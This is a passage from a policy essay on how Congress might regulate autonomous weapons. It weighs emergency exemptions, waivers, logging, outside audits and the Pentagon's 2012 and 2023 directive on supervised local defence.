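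Limits on area and duration prevent a setting made for one emergency from remaining in force afterwards. They work best when a commander has to check current conditions before renewing the setting. In Minab, the relevant conditions had changed about ten years earlier.

Populated areas deserve an extra check, but it only works if somebody knows that people are there. Public maps and websites would have identified the school, so the check should not rely only on military databases. ARI's proposal for certifying military AI could help before a weapon is fielded. Developers would have to list the environments where the weapon hadn't been shown to work, so a commander who moved it from a desert base to a city would know that the earlier approval didn't cover the city.

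### Can outsiders check the emergency?

Logs make a false claim of urgency easier to detect. The Air Force lawyers could question Task Force 9's strikes only because they had both its justifications and the video. An automatic weapon should itself record when it detected the target, how much time remained, and who had switched on the automatic mode, because a justification that the crew writes afterwards is less reliable.

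Somebody outside the unit then has to read the log and be able to act on it. After the Baghuz review, the Pentagon released a summary but not the full report. Human Rights Watch (2022) called the review flawed and urged Congress to step in. An auditor with security clearance could compare secret records with the claimed emergency and publish at least the number of unjustified cases. The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would create a repository of failures involving military AI, but Just Security notes that most of the bills concentrate on technical failures and few require reports of harm to civilians. An automatic weapon that worked perfectly during a false emergency might therefore never appear in such a repository.

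Roberto González, the anthropologist who criticised Slotkin's bill, also asks what penalties personnel would face for breaking these laws. He told Responsible Statecraft that he sees little point in passing them if the penalty is "a slap on the wrist". Penalties for a hurried mistake could make crews hesitate during a real attack, but Congress could punish falsifying a log much more harshly without causing that hesitation.

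### Waivers, expiry dates and votes

Some waivers become routine. In 1995, Congress required the US embassy in Israel to move to Jerusalem by 1999, but let the president postpone the move for six months at a time to protect national security. Presidents of both parties kept postponing it for nearly two decades. Each waiver had an expiry date and had to be reported to Congress, but these limits made little difference because renewing a waiver required only a signature.

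Critics expect something similar with autonomous weapons. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, told Responsible Statecraft that the bills by Slotkin and Gillibrand were "flawed" and had "loopholes", though he gave the senators credit for starting a debate. Michael Klare considers the exceptions strict, and replies that senior officials would have to credibly explain using them. Slotkin's waiver also requires that the weapon's error rate not exceed that of human operators doing similar work. Testers can check this condition, unlike the requirement of "extraordinary circumstances", which is largely a matter of opinion.

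According to Just Security, the Senate committee kept Slotkin's prohibition in its draft but removed the waiver. The prohibition still covers only force used without "appropriate" human judgment. In an emergency, officials who could no longer sign a waiver might decide that very little judgment was appropriate, and they might not have to tell anyone. The Obama administration reinterpreted a law in a similar way in 2011, when it continued air operations in Libya beyond the 60 days that the War Powers Resolution allows without approval from Congress, arguing that the operations did not amount to "hostilities". A waiver that officials have to report may therefore do less damage than a vague rule with no waiver.

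Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed a different exception in their bill. It covers continuously supervised weapons that the defense secretary considers "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, provided Congress receives notice and doesn't object. This exception doesn't depend on urgency, so it could grow to cover most supervised weapons as the technology improves. That may be desirable if the weapons really are safer, but it would amount to Congress replacing the rule.

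Congress's failure to object is also a weak form of consent. Congress can pass a resolution to block a major arms sale, but it has never stopped one that way, partly because the president can veto the resolution. Gillibrand's bill would instead keep a weapon illegal until Congress votes for it. Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association supports putting the burden on the Pentagon like this for nuclear uses of AI. A vote makes sense for a new kind of weapon that searches for targets, but a 60-day waiver that only a vote could extend would be a better compromise for a new drone interceptor that troops need within days.

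Saying no would also be easier in an early vote than in a late one. ARI points out that weapons programmes gain supporters once procurement begins, and that armed forces come to depend on the equipment they have. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put safeguards into the 2027 act, so that the department upholds safety, ethics and its legal obligations while it is still developing military AI.

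### The exemption since 2012

The Pentagon has expanded its 2012 exemption for supervised local defence once. The original covered the defence of staffed bases and crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks. The 2023 revision kept that coverage and added supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets. The addition doesn't mention time-critical attacks. The expansion is modest and the department made it openly, but it loosens the link between the exemption and saving lives in an emergency.

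The weapons people usually cite, such as Phalanx, are older than the directive and do what they did before it. No shoot-down since 2012 with a published inquiry resulted from misuse of the exemption. That is mildly reassuring, but a weapon that wrongly skipped senior review might not cause an accident, and outsiders would probably never hear of the decision to skip the review.

Officials have also had little reason to stretch the exemption. Doing so avoids one review before fielding, which the deputy secretary can waive anyway. Task Force 9, by contrast, could save hours or days on a single strike by claiming self-defence. Under Gillibrand's bill, the same wording would decide whether the military could use a weapon at all, so officials would have a much stronger reason to stretch it than they have had since 2012.
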